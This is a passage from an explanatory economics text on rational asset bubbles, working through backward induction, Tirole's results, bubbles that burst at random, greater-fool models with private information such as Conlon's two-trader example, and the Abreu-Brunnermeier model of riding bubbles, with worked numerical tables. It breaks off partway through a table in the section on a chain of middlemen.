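A bubble in the narrow sense depends on resale, unlike Caballero's overvaluation. The classical objection to such bubbles is that a plan to resell can't work if all traders are rational and all know the last date anyone can trade.

### Working back from the last date

Take again the three-year server that earns $10,000 at the end of each year, with a discount rate of 10 percent. Suppose owners can sell it today, or just after collecting the first or second year's payment.

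On the last trading date, only one payment of $10,000 remains, and it is a year away. A rational buyer will pay at most $9,091 for the server, because $9,091 invested elsewhere at 10 percent would also grow to $10,000. A year earlier, a buyer expects $10,000 plus a server that will sell for $9,091, which together are worth $17,355. Today's buyer expects $10,000 plus a server that will sell for $17,355, and should pay $24,869. This equals the fundamental value, so the right to resell the server adds nothing to its price.

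Now suppose the owner asks for $30,000. The table shows what later buyers would have to pay so that each earlier buyer earns 10 percent.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental value | $24,869 | $17,355 | $9,091 |
| Price needed | $30,000 | $23,000 | $15,300 |
| Bubble | $5,131 | $5,645 | $6,209 |

The last buyer would have to pay $15,300 to receive a single payment of $10,000. Nobody will do that, so nobody will pay $23,000 the year before, and nobody will pay $30,000 today.

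The number of dates makes no difference. If *p* is the price, *d* the payment and *r* the interest rate, a buyer earns the normal return only if

*p*ₜ = (*d*ₜ₊₁ + *p*ₜ₊₁)/(1 + *r*).

The fundamental value follows the same equation. Subtracting one from the other leaves the bubble, *b*:

*b*ₜ₊₁ = (1 + *r*) × *b*ₜ.

This is the same growth condition as in the tests for explosive prices. It also means that if the bubble is zero on the last date, it must be zero on every earlier date. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review of the theory from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explains that a chain of greater fools needs an "ultimate fool" at the end. The argument requires only a last chance to resell, and the asset can keep paying its owner after that.

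Each step back in time requires traders to know more about one another. The last buyer only has to be rational. The buyer before that must also know that the last buyer will be rational, and today's buyer must know that next year's buyer will know this. With a thousand trading dates, there are a thousand such requirements. The argument therefore assumes that the end date and everyone's rationality are common knowledge.

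### Why an offer to trade is bad news

Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, showed that knowing something others don't isn't enough for traders to profit from speculation. The result assumes a finite number of rational traders, none of whom enjoys risk for its own sake. They share a common prior, which means they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. There are also no unrealised gains from trade, so nobody needs the market for another purpose, such as insuring against a risk they already carry.

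Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either $80 or $120, and everyone initially thinks these are equally likely. The owner may since have found out which it is. If a buyer offers $100, an owner who knows the share is worth $120 will refuse, one who knows it is worth $80 will sell, and one who has learned nothing will be indifferent. The buyer is therefore more likely to get the share if it is worth $80 than if it is worth $120. Offering $90 doesn't help, because then only an owner who knows the share is worth $80 will sell.

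The general proof follows the same reasoning. Anyone can refuse to trade, so everyone who trades must expect at least to break even. But one trader's gain is another's loss, so the gains add up to zero, and each trader's expected gain must therefore be exactly zero. Risk-averse traders then stay out, because they would be taking a risk for no expected gain. Risk-neutral traders may still trade, but they don't expect to profit.

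Tirole also found that a bubble fails even without a last date if the number of traders is finite. In one example, traders A and B repeatedly sell each other a share that pays $1 a year forever. Both value a dollar next year at 50 cents today, which makes the share's fundamental value $1. A sells it to B for $2, B sells it back a year later for $3, and the price then goes to $5, $9 and so on. Each price looks reasonable given the next one. A buyer who pays $2 will have $4 in a year, $1 from the dividend and $3 from the sale, which is worth $2 today.

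Each trader can plan a way out. A can sell today for $2 and never buy again, and B can buy, sell once and leave without a loss. They can't both sell and leave, because somebody has to own the share. As Tirole puts it, not everyone can avoid "getting stuck with a hot potato". Together the two plans are worth $2, but all the dividends the share will ever pay are worth only $1.

Tirole didn't conclude that real markets have no bubbles, and he conceded that speculation can be profitable for anyone who finds a "sucker". His result is most useful as a test of other theories, because anyone who claims that rational traders are sustaining a bubble has to say which of its assumptions is false.

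### Bubbles that need an endless supply of buyers

A bubble can last if new traders keep arriving forever. The economist Paul Samuelson described such an economy in 1958, and Caballero's lecture slides, *Bubbles and Speculation*, reduce it to its simplest form. People live for two periods, earn all their income when young and spend it all when old. Suppose each generation earns 3 percent more than the one before, and the only productive investment returns 1 percent. A young person who invests $100 has $101 in old age. If the young instead spend their $100 on a useless object that nobody can copy, they can later sell it to the next generation, which has $103 to spend.

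Every generation gains from this arrangement, although the object's fundamental value is zero. The arrangement works only if there is always a next generation. People who knew they were the last generation would refuse to buy the object, so the generation before them would refuse too, and so on back to the first. The object's price would therefore be zero from the start.

Tirole (1985) added productive capital to the model in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations* and found when such a bubble can last. The bubble grows at the rate of interest, so the economy must grow at least as fast, or the young eventually could not afford to buy it. If the interest rate is 5 percent and the economy grows by 3 percent a year, a bubble worth 1 percent of national income today would exceed national income in about 240 years. Rational traders would foresee this, so they would never start buying.

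Real economies may not meet the condition. Barlevy (2008), in *A Leverage-based Model of Speculative Bubbles*, cites a 1989 study by Andrew Abel and colleagues that tested a more general version of the condition and rejected it. Shares must meet a further condition because they pay dividends. Hirano and Toda (2025), in *Rational Bubbles Attached to Real Assets*, show that, in an economy without overall uncertainty, a share can have a bubble of this kind only if its price rises without limit relative to its dividends.

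Hirano and Toda also describe economies in which a bubble is unavoidable. This can happen when dividends grow more slowly than the economy but faster than the interest rate would be without the asset. If there were no bubble, the interest rate would be so low that the dividends' present value would be infinite. Tirole made a similar claim in 1985, but Pham and Toda (2025), in *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'*, found a counterexample. They showed that the claim holds if the economy starts with enough capital and the dividends are small enough. Tirole's main result, on assets that pay no dividends, still holds.

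Tirole also argued that an asset can carry a bubble only if it is durable and scarce and people share the belief that it is valuable. AI chips are not very durable or scarce, since they go out of date within years and manufacturers keep making more. Shares last longer, but high prices encourage entrepreneurs to found and list new companies, which makes overpriced shares less scarce.

### Bubbles that may burst at any time

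The bubbles described so far last for ever, which makes them a poor model of the internet boom. In 1982 Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described rational bubbles that burst at random. Suppose a bubble of size *b* has a chance *h* of vanishing in the coming year and otherwise grows to *b*′. A risk-neutral investor will hold it only if its average value next year gives the normal return:

(1 − *h*) × *b*′ + *h* × 0 = (1 + *r*) × *b*.

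Dividing both sides by 1 − *h* gives the size of a bubble that survives the year:

*b*′ = *b* × (1 + *r*)/(1 − *h*).

The growth has to make up for the years in which the holder loses everything. The table shows the growth this requires at an interest rate of 5 percent.

| Chance of bursting each year | Yearly growth if it survives | Size after ten years, if it survives | Chance of lasting ten years |
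|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.6 times | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 4.7 times | 35% |
| 20% | 31% | 15 times | 11% |
| 50% | 110% | 1,668 times | 0.1% |

If bubbles have a 20 percent chance of bursting each year, about one in nine lasts ten years. Those that last grow 15-fold and the others end up worth nothing, so investors earn an average of 5 percent a year. Risk-averse investors would want more, so the surviving bubbles would have to grow even faster.

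Every bubble with a constant chance of bursting will eventually burst. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes that investors who are certain of this can still rationally hold the asset, because they don't know when the bubble will burst. So a bubble can last even though it has to end, as long as there is no date by which it must end.

The formula also shows why a bubble can't survive a known end date. According to the survey, the chance of bursting may change as a bubble ages or grows. If the chance rises to 90 percent, a surviving bubble has to become more than ten times as large within a year. If everyone knows the bubble will be gone next year, *h* is 1, the formula divides by zero, and no price increase is big enough to persuade anyone to hold it.

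### How a limit on wealth becomes a last date

A bubble that grows by 31 percent a year soon becomes too big for anyone to buy. Suppose the bubble in AI shares is $1 trillion, and everyone knows that buyers could never put more than $25 trillion into it. If it survives, it reaches $19.9 trillion after eleven years and would have to reach $26.1 trillion after twelve. Buyers can't pay that much, so a buyer in year eleven can't expect enough growth to make up for the risk, and won't buy. A buyer in year ten can predict this and won't buy either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the bubble can't exist today.

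The limit acts as an end date even though nobody has set one. Raising it to $1,000 trillion would only move the purchase nobody can afford from year twelve to year twenty-six. Loans can help some traders buy more, as Tirole pointed out in 1982, but lenders' resources are limited too.

The bubble can avoid the limit only if buyers' wealth grows for ever at least as fast as the bubble does. If *g* is the growth rate of their wealth, this means

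(1 + *r*)/(1 − *h*) ≤ 1 + *g*.

If wealth grows by 3 percent a year and a bubble has a 20 percent chance of bursting each year, the interest rate can't be higher than about −18 percent. Even with a 1 percent chance of bursting, it can't be higher than about 2 percent. A bubble that may burst therefore needs more unusual conditions than one that lasts forever.

Manuel Santos and Michael Woodford studied a wide range of economies in *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997) and concluded that the conditions for rational bubbles are "relatively fragile". It also seems odd that a bubble today should depend on whether the future is infinite or just very long. *Why Bubbles Occur* describes a test of this by Stefano Giglio and colleagues, who compared the prices of homes owned outright in Britain and Singapore with those of homes on leases that run for hundreds of years. Rents that far in the future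 are worth almost nothing today, so the two kinds of home have nearly the same fundamental value. But the lease has an end date, so in theory only the home owned outright can have a rational bubble, which would make it more expensive.

Giglio and colleagues found no difference in price between freeholds and very long leaseholds, even during the housing boom of the mid-2000s. This is good evidence against a bubble that depends on an endless future. It doesn't show that the houses were fairly priced, because both types could have been equally overpriced if buyers didn't reason back from an end date centuries away.

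### What has to fail for a bubble to have a last date

A bubble can exist in a market with a fixed last date only if at least one of these assumptions is false:

- Everyone knows when trading will stop, and knows that everyone else knows. Traders who are unsure when the others will sell may each hope to get out first.
- Everyone knows that everyone else knows the asset is overpriced. Private information can break this assumption, but by Tirole's result there must also be some other reason to trade.
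- Traders with the same information hold the same beliefs. In 1978 J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that traders who disagree may pay more than any of them expects the asset to earn, because each hopes to sell to a later optimist. This also requires a short-sale constraint, which stops pessimists from pushing the price down. The constraint isn't enough by itself, since Tirole's results hold with or without short selling.
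- All traders are rational, and this is common knowledge. If some people buy because prices have been rising, rational traders may buy too and plan to sell to them.
- Nobody has a good reason to accept a losing trade. People who need cash immediately, want to insure against another risk or simply enjoy gambling may accept a bad price.
- Buyers bear their own losses. Somebody who buys with borrowed money can keep the profit if the price rises and leave the lender with much of the loss if it falls. In Barlevy's model, this can sustain a bubble right up to a fixed last date, provided that lenders can't tell speculators from other borrowers.

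## The case that private information can sustain a bubble to a fixed end date

The classical argument requires both the end date and the asset's overpricing to be common knowledge. In *Finite Bubbles with Short Sale Constraints and Asymmetric Information*, Allen, Morris and Postlewaite (1993) kept the end date but gave traders different information. In their example, three rational traders all know that an asset is worthless and that trading will stop after three periods. They still hold it at a positive price because none of them knows whether the others know it is worthless, and each hopes to sell to someone who doesn't.

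### Expected bubbles and strong bubbles

Traders with different information may disagree about an asset's fundamental value, which makes it less clear what counts as a bubble. Allen and colleagues use two definitions. An expected bubble is a price higher than the asset would be worth to any trader who had to keep it to the end. A strong bubble is a price higher than the largest payment any trader thinks possible. For example, if an asset will pay $100 or nothing and everyone thinks these are equally likely, a price of $60 is an expected bubble, because keeping the asset is worth only $50. It isn't a strong bubble, because the asset may still pay $100. Once everyone learns that it will pay nothing, any price above zero is a strong bubble.

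Allen and colleagues also showed that an expected bubble requires every trader to face some chance of later wanting to sell more of the asset than they own and being unable to. A strong bubble also requires that every trader have private information at the time and that the traders' purchases and sales not be common knowledge. By Tirole's result, traders also need a reason to trade besides their private information.

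### An example with two traders

*Simple Finite Horizon Bubbles Robust to Higher Order Knowledge* (Conlon, 2004) presents a simpler version with two risk-neutral traders, here called Ana and Ben. Each starts with one unit of an asset that will pay either $4 or nothing at the end of period 3. There is no interest, and neither trader can sell more than they own.

Before trading starts, each of the two traders privately learns a whole number from 2 to 4. Either both have a 2 or their numbers differ by one. In each period, both hear the same public news about the asset. The news is always good in period 1, may turn bad in period 2 or 3, and stays bad once it turns. A trader with a 2 knows the news will turn bad by period 3. The asset pays $4 only if the news is still good in period 3, which can happen only if one trader has a 3 and the other a 4.

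The price is $1 in period 1. It doubles to $2 in period 2 and $4 in period 3 as long as the news stays good, and falls to zero permanently once the news turns bad. The table lists the eleven possible situations, which economists call states. The last columns show the probability, in sixteenths, that each trader gave each state before learning their number, and who sells in period 2. No one trades in the other periods.

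| State | Ana's number | Ben's number | Last period of good news | Payment | Ana's odds | Ben's odds | Seller in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | $0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | $0 | 1 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | $0 | 2 | 1 | Ana |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | $0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | $0 | 1 | 2 | Ben |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 | $0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 2 | $0 | 1 | 1 | Ben |
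| 8 | 3 | 4 | 3 | $4 | 2 | 1 | Ben |
| 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | $0 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | $0 | 1 | 1 | Ana |
| 11 | 4 | 3 | 3 | $4 | 1 | 2 | Ana |

State 1 is the strong bubble. Both traders have a 2, so both know that the asset is worthless, yet its price in period 1 is $1.

### Why each trader goes along

In period 3 the price equals the payment in every state, so nobody has a reason to trade.

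In period 2, if the news is still good, the seller always has an even number and the buyer has a 3. If Ana has a 2, she knows that the state is 3 and that the price is about to fall to zero, so she is eager to sell for $2. If she has a 4, she knows that the state is 10 or 11 and thinks the two are equally likely, so the asset is worth exactly $2 to her and she is willing to sell.

When Ben has a 3, he can't tell which kind of seller Ana is. He thinks the state is 3, 10 or 11, with 11 twice as likely as each of the others. The asset therefore has an even chance of paying $4, and he is willing to pay $2 for it. There is a one in four chance that Ana knows it is worthless, but he would value it at about $2.67 if he knew she had a 4, and that makes up for the risk. When Ana has the 3 and Ben has the even number, they swap roles.

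In period 1, every trader thinks the news has an even chance of staying good. If Ana has a 2, for example, she gives odds of 1, 1 and 2 to states 1, 2 and 3, and the news stays good only in state 3. To her, the asset is equally likely to end up worth $2 or nothing, so it is worth $1 today. The same calculation gives $1 for a trader with a 3 or a 4, so everyone is content to hold.

So in state 1, Ana knows her asset is worthless but holds it because Ben may have a 3 and buy it from her in period 2. Ben holds his for the same reason. Both know that trading ends after period 3 and that the price will be zero by then. In period 2 the news turns bad, and the price falls to zero before either has sold.

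Backward induction still rules out overpaying in the last period. It also rules out a strong bubble in period 2, because whoever buys then thinks the asset may pay $4. But it doesn't rule one out in period 1. Someone who knew both numbers could tell that Ana will find no buyer in state 1, but Ana can't yet distinguish state 1 from state 3, where she will find one. *Why Bubbles Occur* identifies three states that every bubble of this type needs: one in which everyone knows the asset is overpriced, one in which an informed owner finds an uninformed buyer, and one in which the buyer is glad to have bought.

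Conlon's example also shows that a bubble does not require trades to be hidden, a condition proposed by Allen and colleagues. With only two traders, each knows what the other has bought or sold. But Ben learns nothing from Ana's sale, because she sells whether she has a 2 or a 4. Publishing every trade might therefore not prevent a bubble.

### When traders know that others know

In 1999, during the technology boom, Microsoft's president, Steve Ballmer, said in the *Wall Street Journal* that technology shares, including Microsoft's, were absurdly overvalued. Conlon cites this as a sign that traders in a bubble may know that others think prices are too high. In the three-period example, that knowledge would end the bubble, because if Ana knew that Ben also had a 2, she would know that he wouldn't buy.

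Adding a period allows one more level of knowledge. With four periods, the numbers run from 2 to 5, the price goes from $1 to $2, $4 and $8, and the asset pays $8 only if the news stays good and the traders have a 4 and a 5. Suppose both have a 2 again. Ana knows that Ben has a 2 or a 3, and he would know from either number that the asset is worthless, so she knows that he knows. But if Ben has a 3, he thinks she may have a 4, in which case she would still think the asset may pay, so Ana can't be sure Ben knows that she knows it is worthless.

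Traders in this longer version may even buy an asset they know is worthless. If Ana has a 2 and Ben a 3, both know the asset will pay nothing. But if the news is still good in period 2, Ben buys Ana's unit for $2, hoping she has a 4 and will buy it back for $4 in period 3.

A bubble with *n* levels of knowledge takes at least *n* + 2 periods, a result that Conlon credits to Morris, Postlewaite and Shin (1995), in *Depth of Knowledge and the Effect of Higher Order Uncertainty*. A trader who knows the asset is worthless has to hope for a later buyer who knows less, so each extra level requires another chance to sell. Many levels therefore require extreme payoffs in Conlon's model. With ten levels, an asset that costs $1 in period 1 must have some chance of paying $2,048 in period 12.

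A bubble with a fixed end date can't exist if the overpricing is common knowledge, no matter how many periods there are. Zheng (2008) gives a short proof in *Strong Bubbles and Common Expected Bubbles in a Finite Horizon Model*. Suppose the price is $1 and it is common knowledge that the asset can't pay that much. Whoever holds the asset must think the price could be at least $1 next period. If nobody forgets anything, the overpricing is still common knowledge next period, so somebody must then think the price could be at least $1 in the period after that. The same reasoning applies in every period until the end, when the price equals the payment. It must therefore be possible for the asset to pay at least $1, which contradicts what everyone knows.

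The proof covers only prices above the highest possible payment. In an eight-state example by Zheng, the price is $1 even though it is common knowledge that no trader expects the asset to pay more than about 86 cents on average. For a trader who expects 86 cents, the other 14 cents come from the chance to sell in period 2 to someone who has become more optimistic.

An announcement can thus burst a strong bubble without telling anyone anything new about the asset. If a central bank revealed in state 1 that both traders had a 2, each would learn only that the other also knew, and the price would immediately fall to zero. In a later paper, *Should Central Banks Burst Bubbles?* (2005), Conlon finds that a policy of making such announcements can do harm. If Ana has a 2 and the bank stays silent, she can infer that Ben has a 3. In the example, this raises her estimate of the chance of good news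 in period 2 from one half to two thirds. Owners of worthless assets become more confident of selling them, which can make buyers warier of honest sellers too. When people can produce more of the asset, this harm may outweigh the benefit of stopping wasteful production during the bubble.

### What fails without each condition

The strong bubble is still possible only if traders have different information, have something to gain from trading, and can't sell short.

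If Ana and Ben told each other their numbers, they would have the same information. Anything they both knew would then be common knowledge, including that the asset was worthless, and Zheng's proof would apply.

The gains from trade come from the different odds in the table. If Ben used Ana's odds, he would think in period 2 that the asset had only a one in four chance of paying $4, and he would offer at most $1. If Ana had a 4, she wouldn't sell at that price, because the asset would be worth $2 to her. She would sell only if she had a 2, so Ben shouldn't buy at any positive price. Owners of worthless assets would then have nobody to sell to in period 2 and no reason to hold them in period 1. *Finite Bubbles, Infinite Bubbles, and Crypto Assets* (Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, 2026) observes that later models of finite bubbles also combine private information with gains from trade.

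Short selling would reveal what the informed seller knows. In state 3, Ana knows in period 2 that an asset selling for $2 will soon be worth nothing, so she would want to borrow and sell as many units as possible. If she had a 4, she would think $2 was a fair price and have no reason to do this. Ben would therefore infer from heavy selling that she had a 2, and he would stop buying. Put options, which let their owner sell at a fixed price later, can have much the same effect as short sales.

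Expected bubbles also need a limit on selling for a more general reason. A trader who can always buy or sell a little more will do so until the price equals the price they expect next period. If this is true in every period, today's price equals what the trader expects the asset to pay at the end. The price can stay above that only if the trader may later want to sell more and be unable to.

### The objection that the numbers are too exact

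Conlon concedes that his bubble doesn't survive small changes in the probabilities. For example, suppose Ana's odds for state 3 rise from 2 to 2.1. When she has a 2, she now thinks the news has a 51 percent chance of staying good, so the asset is worth about $1.02 to her in period 1. When she has a 3 or a 4, it is still worth $1. If the price rose to $1.02 whenever Ana had a 2, Ben would know from the price that she had a 2 and would refuse to buy in period 2. The asset would then be worth nothing to her in period 1, and the bubble would collapse.

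Zheng's eight-state bubble survives some changes of this kind, but only if both traders' beliefs change in matching ways. Zheng acknowledges that such changes are a vanishingly small share of all possible changes, but argues that similar states should receive similar shocks. This defence is weak because real traders' beliefs don't change in matching ways.

Other work has simplified the examples. Liu and Conlon (2018) showed in *The simplest rational greater-fool bubble model* that five states are enough for a strong bubble in a standard market and that four are too few. This answers the objection that such bubbles need elaborate circumstances, but a model with fewer states can still depend on exact probabilities.

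Adding noise, as Conlon suggested, is a better answer because traders then find it harder to infer from prices what others know. In Doblas-Madrid (2012), *A Robust Model of Bubbles With Multidimensional Uncertainty*, some people sell because they urgently need cash, so buyers can't tell whether a seller is informed or needs the money. Traders in the model are also unsure when the others will sell.

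Awaya, Iwasaki and Watanabe (2022), in *Rational Bubbles and Middlemen*, go further and describe a bubble that must occur under their model's assumptions. An asset passes along a chain of middlemen to a final user. The middlemen know that it is worthless, and the user may find out too. If the user does, word of this travels back along the chain, but it can get lost between any two people. A middleman who hasn't heard can still hope to sell to somebody who also hasn't heard. Zhang and Zheng (2017), in *A robust reference-dependent model for speculative bubbles*, instead obtain a robust bubble by assuming that traders dislike losses more than they like equal gains.

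### Whether the traders have to disagree

Another objection is that Ana and Ben use different odds, and the example seems to work only if at least one of them has mistaken beliefs. Before learning their numbers, each expects a unit of the asset to pay 75 cents if they never trade, but values it at $1 if they can trade. Trading only moves money between them, so they can't both be right to expect a gain.

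Traders can also trade for insurance instead of because they disagree about probabilities. In Conlon's 2005 paper, the traders agree on the probabilities, but an extra dollar is worth more to one of them in some states because their other income is lower. In the example above, both traders could give state 11 a probability of 3 in 32, with an extra dollar in that state worth twice as much to Ben as to Ana. If the other states are adjusted in the same way, every price and trade stays the same, and both traders can actually benefit. Someone whose job AI may replace has a similar reason to buy AI shares, since the shares would probably do well if that happened.

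Gains can also come from a shortage of money to invest. Liu, White and Conlon (2023), in *A Three-State Rational Greater-Fool Bubble Model with Intertemporal Consumption Smoothing*, assume that some people have good investment opportunities but little wealth, so they sell shares in them to richer investors. Others then sell worthless investments that look similar. This model is closer to how young companies raise money, and it needs only three states.

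These replies deal with the different beliefs better than with the exact numbers. In the insurance version, an extra dollar must have exactly the right value to each trader in every state, and that value can't change as they make or lose money on the asset. Ana and Ben also know every possible state, its odds, and what the other would learn in it, while investors in a new technology don't. Conlon's doubling prices also assume risk-neutral traders, since risk-averse ones would usually want more than a doubling in return for an even chance of losing everything.

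Returns can't easily show whether such bubbles occur. In Conlon's example, the price in period 1 is the same in all eleven states, and traders expect an average return of zero from holding the asset, as they would if it were fairly priced. *Why Bubbles Occur* reports that 21 of the 40 booms in industries' share prices that Greenwood and colleagues studied ended in a fall of at least 40 percent within two years, while prices in the other 19 kept rising. Both this theory and correct pricing predict such a mixture.

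## The case that uncertainty about when others will sell can sustain a bubble

Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew during the internet boom that technology shares were overvalued. He held them anyway, lost heavily and resigned in April 2000. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) try to explain why a rational trader might do this. Traders in their model don't know how soon the others will sell, whereas in Conlon's they don't know who else has realised that the asset is worthless.

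### Finding out one after another

In the model, a share price rises faster than the interest rate. At first the company's prospects justify this growth. At some random moment they stop justifying it, but the price keeps rising at the same speed.

Rational traders discover the overpricing one after another. They know how long it takes for everyone to find out, but not when the overpricing began, so traders who have just found out can't tell whether they are among the first or the last. The bubble bursts once a certain share of the traders have sold. If too few sell, it still bursts a fixed time after the overpricing began.

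Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that these traders sell their shares to buyers who mistakenly expect the price to rise at the same rate forever. One possible explanation is that the buyers are overconfident and wrongly believe they would get an early warning if the company's prospects changed. These buyers have limited money, so the price collapses when they can't buy any more shares.

These mistaken buyers are also why Tirole's result doesn't apply. In Tirole's market, one rational trader's gain is another's loss, but here rational traders can all expect to profit at these buyers' expense.

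### The selling rule

A trader who stays in the market a little longer gains if the price keeps rising and loses if it crashes. Let *g* be the yearly growth of the price, *r* the interest rate, *h* the chance of a crash, expressed as a yearly rate, and *β* the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. A risk-neutral trader should hold as long as

*h* × *β* < *g* − *r*

and sell as soon as the left side is larger.

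Suppose the price grows by 35 percent a year and the interest rate is 5 percent. Over the next month, a $100 share earns about $2.50 more than cash would. If the trader would lose $57 in a crash, they should hold while the chance of a crash that month is below 4.4 percent. If they would lose only $20, they should hold while the chance is below 12.5 percent.

The chance of a crash depends on what the other traders do. Suppose justified growth has about a 5 percent chance of ending each year, after which fundamental value grows only at the interest rate. Suppose also that all the traders find out about the overpricing within 30 months, that the price crashes once 80 percent of them have sold, and that the bubble ends no later than five years after the overpricing began. In the model's only equilibrium, every trader holds for about ten months after finding out.

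A trader is safe for the first four of those months, because even if they were the last to find out, too few others will have sold to cause a crash. After that, the chance of a crash starts at about 3.5 percent a month and rises, because each month without a crash rules out some of the cases in which the trader found out late. After ten months it reaches 4.4 percent, and the trader sells.

The price falls 57 percent about 34 months after the overpricing began. By then every trader has known about the overpricing for at least four months. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

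| | Time each trader waits | Life of the bubble | Fall in price | Traders who sell in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 months | 34 months | 57% | 80% |
| All find out within 12 months | 1 month | 11 months | 24% | 80% |
| Price grows by 20% a year | 3 months | 27 months | 29% | 80% |
| Final date after 30 months | 8 months | 30 months | 53% | 74% |

In the last row, too few traders sell to break the price, so the bubble survives until its final date.

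Many fund managers have another reason to wait before selling, because clients may leave a manager who misses a boom. Julian Robertson's Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares and closed before it was clear that the boom's critics were right. Abreu and Brunnermeier leave this pressure out of their main model, so the bubble in that model doesn't depend on it.

### Why reasoning backwards does not end the bubble

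Traders in this model can still reason back from the final date. In the first example, if nobody else sold before that date, a trader would do best to sell about 27 months after finding out. But if everyone did that, the price would crash earlier, so it would be best to sell at 20 months instead. Repeating the argument gives 16 months, then 13, and so on.

The waiting time settles at about ten months here, instead of shrinking to zero as it does in the classical argument. An earlier crash is smaller because the bubble has had less time to grow, so each step gives traders less reason to sell sooner.

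The overpricing also never becomes common knowledge before the crash. Levin (2006) explains in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the model, that each further level of knowledge takes as long to reach as the first. In the example, everyone knows about the overpricing after 30 months, but everyone knows that everyone knows only after 60 months, long after the crash.

But traders in this model don't know the exact final date. A trader who finds out about the overpricing today knows only that the final date is between 30 and 60 months away. If all the traders knew when the overpricing began, they would know the final date too. Levin notes that each would then try to sell just before the others, and the bubble would never start. So the model explains how a bubble can last when everyone knows it must end within a few years, but not when everyone knows the exact date.

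### What news does to the price

News can end this bubble even if it contains no new information about the company. If traders treat a surprise event as a signal to sell, those who have known about the overpricing for long enough will sell at the same time, and the bubble may burst. A sudden fall in the price can have the same effect.

If the price holds, the traders who sold learn that fewer people knew about the bubble than they had feared. They buy back in, including some who had sold before the news, so the failed attack strengthens the bubble for a time.

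An event that everyone expects has no such effect in the main model. Suppose traders planned to sell together on a particular Friday. More of them would try to sell than the mistaken buyers could absorb, so some would get the lower price after the crash. Each trader would therefore want to sell on Thursday instead, and the plan would fail.

Much of this depends on the model's assumption that sales don't affect the price until they reach the breaking point. If each sale moved the price a little, traders could work out from the price how many others had left, and so when the overpricing began. Abreu and Brunnermeier acknowledged this but expected a fuller model with noisy prices to give similar results.

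### Bubbles without mistaken buyers

In Doblas-Madrid's 2012 model of such a bubble, all the traders are rational. The price rises because traders' incomes grow and they invest the money in the asset. More noise makes informed sales harder to detect, which gives each trader a better chance of selling before the crash.

Growing incomes don't fully explain where so much new money comes from. *Credit-Fuelled Bubbles* (Doblas-Madrid and Lansing, 2016) replaces growing incomes with loans. Investors borrow against the asset, so a higher price lets them borrow more, and buying with the borrowed money pushes the price higher still. The early sellers sell at the peak, and those who bought from them lose money and default. Looser lending limits and lower interest rates both make the bubble larger.

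These models need prices to grow very fast, at least when there is little noise. In the version by Araujo and Doblas-Madrid, traders belong to groups that plan to sell one after another, and the first group's sales end the boom. A trader deciding whether to wait one last period faces at least an even chance that another group is already selling.

Suppose a trader who waits one more period has an even chance of being caught in a crash, and the price rises 80 percent relative to a safe investment each period. All amounts here are measured relative to that investment. If every group sells one period after learning that the asset is overpriced, a trader with $100 at stake who waits ends up with either $180 or, after a crash, about $31. The average is about $105, so waiting is worthwhile. If every group instead planned to wait two periods, the bubble would be larger and a crash would leave only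 $17. The average would be about $99, so a trader would do better to sell early. If the price rose only 50 percent each period, nobody would hold an asset they knew was overpriced for even one period. Bubbles can be arbitrarily long only if the price at least doubles each period.

*A finite model of riding bubbles* (Doblas-Madrid, 2016) addresses a related criticism, that the earlier models work only if prices could keep growing at extraordinary rates forever. In this model, traders wait for different lengths of time, depending on what their private information suggests the asset is worth. A bubble can then arise even when the boom has to end.

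### What the last buyer gets

The earlier models also leave the ending vague. They set the percentage by which the price will fall and the latest date this can happen, but don't derive either from what the asset pays. Araujo and Doblas-Madrid argue that this leaves the problem of backward induction unsolved, because backward induction starts with what the last buyer gets.

In the 2026 model, the asset pays a single dividend on a random date and is worthless afterwards. The size of the dividend depends on the date. Each trader has private information about the date, and in every period some traders urgently need cash and sell everything they have. The others spend all their new income on the asset, so its price grows as fast as their incomes. Whether the bubble requires an endless future depends on how quickly the dividend increases the later it is paid.

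If the dividend grows faster than incomes, a late enough dividend is always worth at least as much as the price. In one example, the dividend can't arrive before period 100, and no bubble is possible from period 200. Each trader knows the latest period in which the dividend could arrive and plans to sell then. The trader holds the overpriced asset for 100 periods if that period is 100, for 50 if it is 150, and for one if it is 199.

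Everyone in this example knows that bubbles can't occur after period 200. Backward induction still fails, because traders don't know when the others will sell, and the chain of possible buyers ends with someone who would buy the asset to keep because they think the dividend alone is worth the price.

If the dividend grows more slowly than incomes, or is always zero, every buyer may have to count on reselling. The bubble can then survive only if there is no last possible date for it to end. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model has no such date, and it corresponds to the borderline case in which dividends and incomes grow at the same rate.

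In this model, a bubble with a known limit requires a possible outcome in which the asset is worth its price. Shares in an AI developer can meet this condition because the developer might become enormously profitable, but a digital token can't if everyone knows it will never pay anything.

### A chain of middlemen

In *Rational bubbles and middlemen*, everyone knows how many trades there will be. The middlemen also know whether the asset is worthless, but not whether the final user knows, because news of this can get lost as it passes back along the chain.

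Suppose there are four middlemen between the owner and the user, and the asset is worth either $240 to the user or nothing. There are eight equally likely situations. In one, the asset is valuable. In the other seven it is worthless, and they differ in who knows this: nobody, only the user, the user and the last middleman, and so on back to the owner. Sellers can charge the most that buyers are willing to pay.

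A user who has heard nothing thinks the asset is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, so pays $120. The last middleman, who knows it is worthless but hasn't heard that the user knows, thinks there is an even chance of selling it for $120, so pays $60. Working back through the chain gives the other prices.

| Buyer who has heard nothing | Chance of reselling | Price paid for a worthless asset |
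|---|---|---|
| First middleman | 80% | $24 |
| Second middleman | 75% | $30 |
| Third middleman | 67% | $40 |
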